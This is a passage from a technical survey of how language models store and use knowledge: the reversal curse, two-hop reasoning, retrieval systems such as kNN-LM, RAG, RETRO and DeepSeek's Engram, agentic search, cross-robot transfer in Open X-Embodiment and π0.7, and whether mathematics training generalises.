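In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, this rewards the model for predicting the film after the name. The model also has to predict the name, but only from the text before it, which does not include the film. Training therefore raises P(film | name) but does not directly raise P(name | film).

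*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a version of the reversal curse occurs in a simplified model that stores its facts in one matrix of weights. Training on statements that go from A to B fills in the block of the matrix that links A to B, but leaves the block that links B to A at zero.

In principle, a model could still work out the reverse from what it has stored, using Bayes' rule:

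P(A | B) = P(A) P(B | A) / Σ P(A′) P(B | A′),

where the sum runs over every name A′ the model knows. To find the director of a film, it would have to consider each name in turn and ask how likely that person is to have directed the film. A model that must answer at once has no obvious way to do this for thousands of names.

### Joining two facts

Answering a question may also require combining two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, who each fictional character was married to and where the spouse was born. The models learned, for instance, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then had to answer questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data included the two-step question and its answer, so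 the models had practice with the task. On the other 243, they did well if they could first write down the spouse's name. Without that step, their accuracy was no better than chance.

The order in which a transformer's layers store facts does not seem to fully explain this failure. A transformer processes its input through its layers in a fixed sequence, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts were stored in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, giving an accuracy of around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also made Llama learn the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, and this did not help.

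They suspect instead that the model represents Hay in two incompatible ways. It learns about the marriage by producing "Hay" as an output, and about the birthplace by receiving "Hay" as an input. When the model writes the name down, the output becomes an input.

The failure at least partly disappeared under three conditions. Llama answered some of the questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and also when both were in the prompt. The first result may not involve joining facts, because a model that sees Russ and Showing in one document can learn to associate them directly. In the third and more informative condition, the researchers trained Llama on only the first fact, such as an invented person's favourite programming language, and relied on pretraining for the second, such as who created that language. Llama then answered about 20% of the two-step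 questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. It gave the first fact correctly more than 99% of the time and the second about 65% of the time, so perfect joining would have produced roughly 64% correct answers. This shows that models can join facts internally, but Balesni and colleagues could not explain why learning one fact in pretraining makes such a difference.

Newer models are much better at combining facts learned in pretraining. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% when the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which gave the model more room to compute, and 46% and 18%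 without the count. Gemini has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some answers may still have used hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions with four or more steps without written reasoning, though not reliably.

### The same facts in the prompt

In the experiments so far, models handled facts in the prompt better than facts learned through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt (only an eighth of them for the largest sets). They measured which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

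The model with the facts in its prompt scored almost perfectly on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from picking one of the four names at random. It always picked a name it had been trained to output, and the correct name was never among those.

The prompt also helped with deductions, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than guessing, perhaps because word associations sometimes lead to the right conclusion, but the prompt did much better than fine-tuning.

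The gap was smaller on articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because related facts provided clues. If an article says that eagles have wings, a model may guess that eagles are birds without reversing "birds include eagles". Neither method did well when the only fact the model knew about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

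The advantage of putting the facts in the prompt also depends on the model. On some tests, including the deductions, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Google's models.

They then used prompting, the stronger method, to improve fine-tuning. A language model read the training documents and wrote rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which were added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set matched or beat prompting in many tests. However, the fine-tuned model had not learned to reverse facts by itself, because another model had already written the reversals.

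### Retrieving the original training episode

Writing out conclusions in advance requires guessing which ones will matter. The alternative is to keep the original experience and consult it when a question comes up. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from psychology. In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water. When they were hungry later, they ran straight to the food. They had learned where it was before they had any use for it, which psychologists call latent learning.

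One of the new tests used 4,096 invented codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. Some documents listed a code's full definition, and others used the code to encrypt a message. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. A transformer trained on these documents could recite the definitions, and it could encrypt the missing symbols if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it almost always failed to encrypt them. A second test, on reversible relations between 1,000 invented entities, had the same result.

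The researchers then trained and tested a version with retrieval. Before each task, it received a few earlier documents, at least one of which contained the necessary information. This version did very well on both tests. Neither larger training batches nor irrelevant documents produced the same benefit, so the improvement came from the content of the retrieved documents.

Retrieval helped less in more complicated settings. In one, an agent had to find its way through familiar mazes to objects it had often passed but never had to reach. Retrieval raised its success rate, but the agent still did far worse than with familiar goals. The benefit was small on a version of the nonsense-word articles.

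The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. Some training documents in the reversal test contained both a fact and its reverse. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 12%. After a similar change to the code test, accuracy with retrieval was about 6%. Lake and Baroni's network likewise needed practice with new words before it could use "jump" in new commands.

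The main limitation is that the researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so the experiments show what perfect retrieval could achieve. A real system has to find the document itself, perhaps from only a vague question.

### Reversed text and other training objectives

If models learn facts only in the direction they are trained on, one remedy is to train them in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order. On an artificial task, this raised accuracy on reversed facts from zero to 95.8% when names had two words, but only to 2.0% when they had five, because reversing the text also reversed the words within each name. Keeping the words of each name in their normal order raised accuracy to 100% for both name lengths.

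Results were weaker on real celebrities. A model with 1.4 billion parameters named the child of a given parent 3.6% of the time after this training, compared with 0.9% for a normal model trained with the same amount of computation. Even in the easier direction, from celebrity to parent, neither model got more than 2% right, so they were probably too small to know most of these facts. Golovneva and colleagues also point out that more web data may not be enough, because most facts are rare and a fact that appears only once appears in only one order.

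Another option is to change what the model predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two such methods. The first hides random words and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. The second keeps next-word prediction but precedes the complete text with a copy that has gaps. The table shows accuracy on reversed facts, where ordinary next-word training scored close to zero.

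| Test | Restoring hidden words | Next word, after a copy with gaps | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns can't be compared fairly in the last two rows, because they come from different pretrained models, BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B. The last column is more important because it shows that these methods work only if the model sometimes has to predict A from B, the direction the test requires.

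Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a shared representation of each fact and its reverse. The network's internal activity was very different for the two, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. With these methods, the network seems to store two facts instead of one that works in both directions, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them.

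### How much of the problem remains

The reversal curse is now mild for well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete the original passage, as evidence that it had stored the fact, and then asked about the fact in both directions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when the question reversed that order. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

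The models had no extra trouble with reversed questions when they could choose from four answers. A model can check each of the four names in the forward direction, which is the calculation in Bayes' rule with four candidates instead of thousands. The result therefore does not quite support Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that models store the link in both directions and merely fail to recall it. Written reasoning could help in the same way, if the model lists possible answers and checks them.

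Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps a model recall facts it can otherwise hardly reach, but that inventing a false fact while reasoning makes a wrong final answer more likely. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models do not search their memory as well as they could by default, and RL can improve this.

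The Wikipedia test probably understates the problem for new facts, because other web pages may state the same facts in the opposite order. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents has no other pages to supply the reversed facts. In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues still found almost no correct reversals when they taught Gemma 3 new facts by ordinary next-word training. If the company's documents always name an engineer before the part that engineer designed, the company should add sentences that name the part first, or supply the relevant document with each question.

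## Looking up knowledge instead of storing it: retrieval

A company that supplies the relevant document with each question first has to find that document. Retrieval systems automate the search, usually in four steps:

1. Split the documents into short passages, or chunks.
2. Use a neural network to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar chunks get similar vectors.
3. Turn the question into a vector too, and find the chunks whose vectors are nearest to it.
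4. Give those chunks to the model, which bases its answer on them as well as on its weights.

If retrieval works, a developer can prepare a model for a new domain, or correct an outdated fact, by changing the documents, which takes much less computation than retraining.

### Three designs

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, leaves a trained model as it is. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, run the model over a collection of text and store an entry for every word. Each entry pairs the word with a vector for the text before it. To predict the word after a new text x, the system finds the stored vectors kᵢ nearest to the vector f(x). Each of these neighbours votes for the word stored with it, and closer neighbours count for more:

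p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σᵢ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), summed over the neighbours stored with the word y.

Here d is the distance between two vectors. The system then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x).

Suppose the next word is a rare surname. The model gives it a probability of 0.1, but the surname follows most of the similar texts in the store, so the neighbours give it 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

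Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in 2020. RAG looks up whole passages, once per question. One network encodes questions and another encodes passages. Both have learned from examples to place a question close to passages that answer it. A language model then reads the question together with the retrieved passages and writes an answer. The name now covers almost any system that adds retrieved text to a language model's prompt.

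RETRO, introduced by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, feeds retrieved passages into the layers of the network. It divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it looks up similar chunks in its database, along with the 64 tokens that followed each of them in the original document. A small second network encodes these passages, and every third layer of the main network, starting with the sixth, has an extra attention step that uses these encodings. Retrieved text can therefore affect the network's intermediate computations, whereas in kNN-LM it only changes the final probabilities. RETRO also stores one vector per chunk instead of one per word, so its index of Wikipedia was 215 gigabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for kNN-LM.

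### Better predictions, largely through copying

The usual score for these systems is perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ)),

where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gave to word t of a test text. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely words.

On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, kNN-LM reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although the store held only text the model had already trained on. It helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts, which the weights had not captured well. But *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations recovers 55% of the perplexity reduction without any retrieval.

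Khandelwal and colleagues also tested retrieval in a new domain. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Retrieving from a store of other books lowered this to 20.47 without further training, while a model trained on books reached 11.89, so retrieval closed a little over 60% of the gap. But the store has to suit the domain. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* that a store of mathematics textbooks lowered Llama 2's perplexity on such books from 7.90 to 7.23, while a store of mostly news and Wikipedia raised it to 8.75.

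RETRO's results suggested that a database could replace most of a model's parameters. With 7.5 billion parameters and a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, RETRO predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. It did no better than a similar model without retrieval on mathematics problems and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the passages it retrieved for these were unhelpful. After fine-tuning, RETRO correctly answered 45.5% of a set of real search-engine questions, compared with 44.5% for RAG and 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval.

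Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt a small version of RETRO to find out where its advantage came from. Retrieval lowered the average loss by 11%, with the largest reduction on computer code (42%) and the smallest on Wikipedia (3%). They then grouped the test tokens by how many consecutive tokens, ending with the token itself, also appeared in a retrieved passage. When five tokens matched, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no match. Retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance for tokens with no match, so almost the entire gain came from copying.

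Borgeaud and colleagues had checked for this problem and found that RETRO still had an advantage on chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the database, which they took as evidence that it did more than copy. But a match of two or three tokens is enough to make the next one much easier to predict, so their threshold was too high to rule out copying. The rebuilt model had only 425 million parameters and about 2.5% as much data as the original, and Norlund and colleagues speculate that larger versions do improve on tokens without a match.

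Copying is fine when the task is to supply a name or a date. But copying can raise a model's prediction score, so comparing that score with Gopher's gives little evidence of whether a small model with a database can do what a large model can.

### Whether better recall brings better reasoning

Geng and colleagues added kNN-LM to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. When the store matched the domain, perplexity improved, and results on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive improved slightly. Most scores on reasoning tasks fell. Llama 2 solved 14.8% of a set of school mathematics problems without retrieval and 13.5% with the store of mathematics textbooks. Many of the other losses were under one point, and a few scores rose, so the evidence that retrieval didn't help reasoning is stronger than the evidence that it hurt.

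Perplexity can improve without any gain in reasoning, as the mixing formula shows. In the surname example, good neighbours raised the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.275, which raises its log probability by 1.01. Useless neighbours, which give the right word no probability, would lower it from 0.1 to 0.075, which reduces the log probability by only 0.29. If the neighbours help this much with a quarter of the words and are useless for the rest, perplexity still falls. But the answer to a reasoning question may be a single number that no similar text contains. When asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, a model correctly answered 11 on its own but answered 10 with kNN-LM, which had found passages where a number came next.

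To test whether poor retrieval was the cause, Geng and colleagues made sure the right answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's score rose from 55.8% to 95.6% on multiple-choice science questions, but only from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, where many questions require combining facts from two articles. Better retrieval would help, but a system that can only raise the probability of stored words cannot combine what it finds.

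RAG does not have this limitation, because the language model reads the passages and can reason about them. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested how well models do this. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the passages supplied with a question contained enough information to answer it, and its judgements matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. The passages contained too little information for 55.4% of the questions in a set that requires up to four facts per question.

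Even when the passages contained enough information, all the models gave some wrong answers, for instance because they failed to combine the facts. When the passages contained too little, the models often guessed. Retrieval seemed to make them less cautious: Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without it but only 52% with it, although GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Refusing whenever the passages fall short would be too strict, since the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. They had learned some of the answers in training and could guess others, as with yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues did better by combining the judgement about the passages with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%. The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about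 current ones.

### Wrong and conflicting passages

Joren and colleagues count retrieved passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, even a false one, so their check does not protect against an error in a document. They also cite earlier experiments in which researchers replaced a name in a passage with a wrong one or had a language model write text supporting a false answer.

kNN-LM resolves conflicts between stored and retrieved knowledge by taking a weighted average of the two predictions. Geng and colleagues asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK. The model alone correctly predicted Tesco, but one retrieved passage contained "Supermarket giant" followed by Asda, and the combined system predicted Asda. Suppose the model assigns Tesco a probability of 0.5 and Asda 0.4, while the retrieved neighbours assign them 0.1 and 0.8. If the neighbours' weight, λ, is 0.25,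 Tesco ends up with 0.40 and Asda with 0.50. The weight is the same for every word, so the system can't discount a neighbour that is similar only in wording.

A language model can compare the passages in its prompt with what it learned in training, but no fixed rule determines which to use when they conflict. The model should rely on the passage if a law changed last month, but on its training if a web page contains a mistake. A date, the reputation of the source or a third document may resolve the conflict, but a system that retrieves only once cannot search for these afterwards. When the passages contradict each other and don't resolve the difference, Joren and colleagues treat the information as insufficient, and the ideal response is to decline to answer or ask for more information.

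### Relevant documents with different wording

All these tests assume that a relevant passage resembles the question, but often it does not. A programmer with a description of what a program should do may need a manual page that shares hardly any words with that description. A student may need a solved problem that uses the same theorem in an unrelated setting.

Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,384 such questions for *BRIGHT* from economics, biology, programming, mathematics and other fields. For questions from online forums, they counted a page as relevant if a good answer had linked to it and three reviewers agreed that it helped. They added misleading pages on the same topic, found through Google. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of a system's first ten results. The leading retriever of the time scored 59.0 on ordinary tests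 and 18.3 on BRIGHT. Similarity in topic and wording was a good cue for relevance on the ordinary tests but failed on BRIGHT, just as grass fails as a cue for recognising cows when they are on a beach.

Having a language model reason about the question first, then searching with that reasoning, raised scores by up to 12.2 points. The reasoning may name the theorem or function that the question leaves out. Retrievers trained for such questions have also improved. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, report that the best of 13 retrievers scored 33.8 without the reasoning step. That is still low, and *QReason* (September 2026) continues to use BRIGHT as a challenging test.

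### Models that search repeatedly

In agentic search, a language model chooses what to search for, reads the results, and searches again until it has enough to answer. It can pick up the right search terms along the way. Someone who asks why a newly learned word suddenly turns up everywhere may not know the term "Baader–Meinhof phenomenon", but once the model has generated the term or read it on a page, an ordinary keyword search will find other pages about it.

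Zhao and colleagues measured this on an extended version of BRIGHT's forum questions, for which experts had listed the separate points a good answer should cover. With a single search per question, keyword matching scored 40.3 and the best neural retriever 68.0. They then gave each retriever to the same agent, based on GPT-5 mini, and let it choose how many searches to run. Its answers averaged 4.42 out of 5 with keyword search and 4.43 with the best retriever. The agent needed 5.7 rounds of searching with keyword search and 5.1 with the best retriever. A capable agent can thus make up for a crude search tool by searching more. The marks came from another model, GPT-5, which might miss differences that an expert would notice.

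The agent also failed in ways that a single search cannot. In one case it searched 13 times without finding either relevant document about a piece of robotics software, then wrongly concluded that the developers had abandoned a feature. In another, 12 differently worded searches returned 60 results but only 28 distinct documents. On a two-part question about climate data, it spent all seven rounds on one part. It sometimes found what it needed at once but kept searching.

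The strongest models are now very good at finding obscure facts. BrowseComp tests this with questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement listed scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. In a separate test in August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, measured 89.0% for Opus 5 with up to 25 turns of searching. That test had a margin of error of two to three points either way, so the order of the top three models in OpenAI's list means little. A high score on BrowseComp does not guarantee good results on questions like BRIGHT's, which ask for an explanation that draws on several documents.

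Models can search their own past work in the same way. In long programming sessions, older models replaced earlier parts of the session record with a summary, which might omit why a fix had failed. OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search the full record instead.

### Engram: a lookup table inside the network

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has moved the lookup into the model itself. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) begin by observing that a transformer has to recompute even fixed phrases each time. They cite an analysis of how a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the internal representation of "Wales" stood for the country. By the fourth layer it stood for a royal title, and only in the sixth did it stand for Diana herself.

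Their module, Engram, takes the last two and the last three tokens at each point in the text. A fixed formula converts each of these short sequences into row numbers in a very large table, and the module reads out the vectors stored there. Different phrases sometimes share a row, and the same phrase can mean different things, so a gate decides how much of the result to use:

α = σ(h · k / √d).

h is the network's current representation of the text, and k is a version of the retrieved vector, both scaled to a standard size. d is the number of dimensions, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector does not fit the context, α is close to 0 and the vector has little effect. α changes from word to word, unlike the fixed λ of kNN-LM. Because α measures only how well an entry fits the context, a false entry can still receive a high weight.

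Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many subnetworks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active at a time, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters, the Engram model had 55 selectable experts instead of 72. The scores are percentages.

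| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

It is surprising that a memory helps more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues propose that, with the table, the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. Consistent with this, they found that the representations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model. The Engram model's early layers were also closer to the final prediction. They suggest that the table also reduces the need to use attention on neighbouring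 words, so more of it can go to words further back. After both models had trained on longer texts, the Engram model scored 97.0% on a test of finding several facts hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2% for the other.

Switching off the table in the finished model cut its TriviaQA score to 29% of the original, while the score on a reading test, which supplies the answer in the text, stayed at 93%. This is consistent with the table storing facts while the rest of the network processes text. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because removing a part that the network has learned to rely on also disrupts it in other ways, so Cheng and colleagues concentrate on these two extremes. The similarity between layers is also only indirect evidence that extra depth caused the better reasoning scores. In smaller models of a fixed size, the best results came from giving the table 20 to 25% of the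 parameters that are inactive at any one time, and performance declined when the table took much more than that from the experts.

This comparison is fairer than the one between RETRO and Gopher because data, size and computation are more closely matched. But Engram lacks the main advantage of retrieval for new domains. Its table holds vectors learned in training instead of documents, so a developer cannot add a law passed last month by adding a page of text.

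## Learning one representation for many tasks: robots, and mathematics training

Engram's table is useful for many tasks because the same phrases recur in all of them. A shared representation extends this reuse to the whole encoding of the input. Recognising a cup, describing it and picking it up all require finding its outline and handle in an image. If one network learns all three tasks, the examples for each also train the part that finds outlines and handles, so the network has less left to learn for each task. Pretraining on web images or artificial tables also relies on this reuse.

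### How much data sharing can save

Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, calculated the possible saving. The learner has one representation f, which turns an input x into features, and a separate output function gᵢ for each task i:

prediction for task i = gᵢ(f(x)).

Baxter proved that, with n tasks, results in training are a reliable guide to results on new examples if the number of examples per task is

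m = O(a + b/n).

Here a depends on how many output functions the learner has to choose from, b depends on how many representations it has to choose from, and O(·) means "up to a constant factor". If a = 10 and b = 1,000, and we ignore the constant, a single task needs 1,010 examples, but 100 tasks that share a representation need only 20 each. That is 2,000 examples in total, compared with 101,000 for learning the tasks separately.

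A further task of the same kind would need only about *a* examples, or 10 here. This guarantee holds only if the learner has first trained on a number of tasks proportional to *b*, so 100 tasks might not be enough. Baxter uses handwritten digits to explain why many tasks are needed. A representation that reports only whether an image shows a 1 is perfect for recognising 1s and useless for recognising any other character. A learner trained only to recognise 1s cannot rule out this representation, so it needs examples from many character-recognition tasks.

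The saving assumes that one representation suits all the tasks. If they need incompatible features, the average loss stays high however much data the learner has, because the formula guarantees only that training results are reliable, not that they are good. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) adds that the upper bound on examples per task never rises as tasks are added, and that the benefit ranges from nothing to a reduction in proportion to 1/n. In practice, training on one task can still make a model worse at another. This negative transfer can happen when a network is too small for all its tasks, or when later training overwrites something an earlier task needs.

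### One model for many robot arms

Robot data are expensive to collect, and most laboratories have recordings of only one or two types of robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot. The experiments used nine types of robot arm.

Robot arms differ in their joints, so the team described each action by what the gripper does. The model outputs three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for how far the gripper opens, and software rescales these for each robot. Even so, the numbers represent positions for some robots and speeds for others, and the coordinate axes differ too. The model therefore has to infer which convention applies from the camera images and the instruction.

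O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing networks, RT-1 and RT-2, on the pooled data and called the new versions RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-1 has 35 million parameters, and RT-2 has 55 billion and starts from a model pretrained on web images and text. RT-1-X beat the original laboratory's method on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate across all five was 50% higher in relative terms. The table shows success rates in per cent for robots that already had large datasets.

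| Robot | Original method | RT-1, data from this robot only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, tested at Stanford | 13 | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| WidowX arm, tested at Berkeley | 13 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Google's robot | – | 92 | 73 | 91 |

RT-1-X beat the original method on the WidowX arm, but in all three tests it did worse than the same network trained on one robot's data. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the network was too small for so much varied data, which makes this a case of negative transfer. RT-2-X avoided this drop in performance, but it is more than 1,500 times larger than RT-1 and was pretrained on web data, so the table does not show how much the other robots' data helped it.

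A fairer test compares RT-2 with RT-2-X on Google's robot. On skills missing from that robot's own data but present in recordings from the WidowX, a different arm, RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8% when it was trained without the WidowX recordings, so much of the gain came from them. Pooling data made almost no difference with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%.

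Model size and pretraining also mattered. A 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2-X scored only 14.5% on the WidowX skills. Giving it recent camera images as well as the current one raised this to 44.4%, but without web pretraining it scored zero. O'Neill and colleagues did not test any robot that was entirely absent from the training data.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested a model from the company Physical Intelligence in homes it had never encountered. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms. About 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from sources such as fixed robot arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and web images with captions or questions. The model also learned to name the next step of a task, such as "pick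 up the plate", before moving.

In three real homes that were not in the training data, the robots put dishes in the sink, items in drawers and clothes in a laundry basket. Black and colleagues report consistent success, though they gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes scored about 50%.

They also varied the number of training homes from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of examples the same. Performance in mock homes generally improved with more training homes. With 104 homes, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Models trained without data from the other robots and the web did much worse, even when their training included data from the test homes.

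Removing the data from either the fixed arms in homes or the laboratory robots significantly reduced performance, and removing both reduced it further. Removing web data made no significant difference to the household tasks overall, but it made the robot worse at choosing the next step and at following instructions about kinds of object missing from the robot data. These tests reduced the variety and quantity of data together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

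A test of the company's later model distinguishes between them. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained one version without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse than the second on short tasks for which the team had collected no data. π0.7 came out in April and was still the newest named model on Physical Intelligence's list in October. It followed instructions far more reliably than π0.5 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it.

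π0.7 can also transfer a delicate skill to a different robot. Ai and colleagues had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms, and never on a pair of much larger and heavier industrial arms. π0.7 folded T-shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had not folded shirts with them before, succeeded in 80.6%. When using the small arms, operators usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table. π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from above with the large arms, which suits the position of their gripper better, so it was not just replaying the recorded movements.

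For this test, a second model gave π0.7 pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The pictures also help when an instruction contradicts the training data. The recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, never the reverse, so a robot could learn to ignore the instruction and act on the scene alone. The scene is then a spurious feature, like the grass behind a cow. π0.7 needed the pictures to do well when asked to move food from the microwave to the fridge.

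Adding data can also make a model worse if some of the data shows poor work. When Ai and colleagues added slower and clumsier recordings of laundry folding, a version of π0.7 trained without quality labels could get worse. A version trained with labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving. At test time, the user asks for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The negative transfer therefore came partly from the lack of labels separating good examples from bad ones.

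Transfer is still incomplete. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Long new tasks are harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person told it each step. The company could later train the part of the system that chooses the steps on these spoken instructions, after which the robot worked without a coach. π0.5 had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills hidden behind its own arm, and sometimes kept opening and closing the same drawer.

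It is also hard to say how new the air fryer was to π0.7. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some related data from another laboratory. Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may be "remixing" familiar skills, and argue that this is what compositional generalisation means. The distinction between remixed and new skills may not matter to a user, but it makes the 60% to 80% figure a poor guide to how the model would perform on tasks unlike any in its training data.

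### Whether mathematics training improves other abilities

Developers train language models heavily on mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether this training also improves performance on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. In RL, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows the average percentage score for each group of four tests.

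| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Both methods improved mathematics by similar amounts, but supervised fine-tuning made performance on the last group much worse. It also lowered the score on a programming test from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%. RL also raised the score on questions about a conversation from 10.0% to 28.2%, but hardly changed the score on following instructions. Among more than 20 existing models, gains in mathematics transferred more consistently in those trained with RL, whatever their size.

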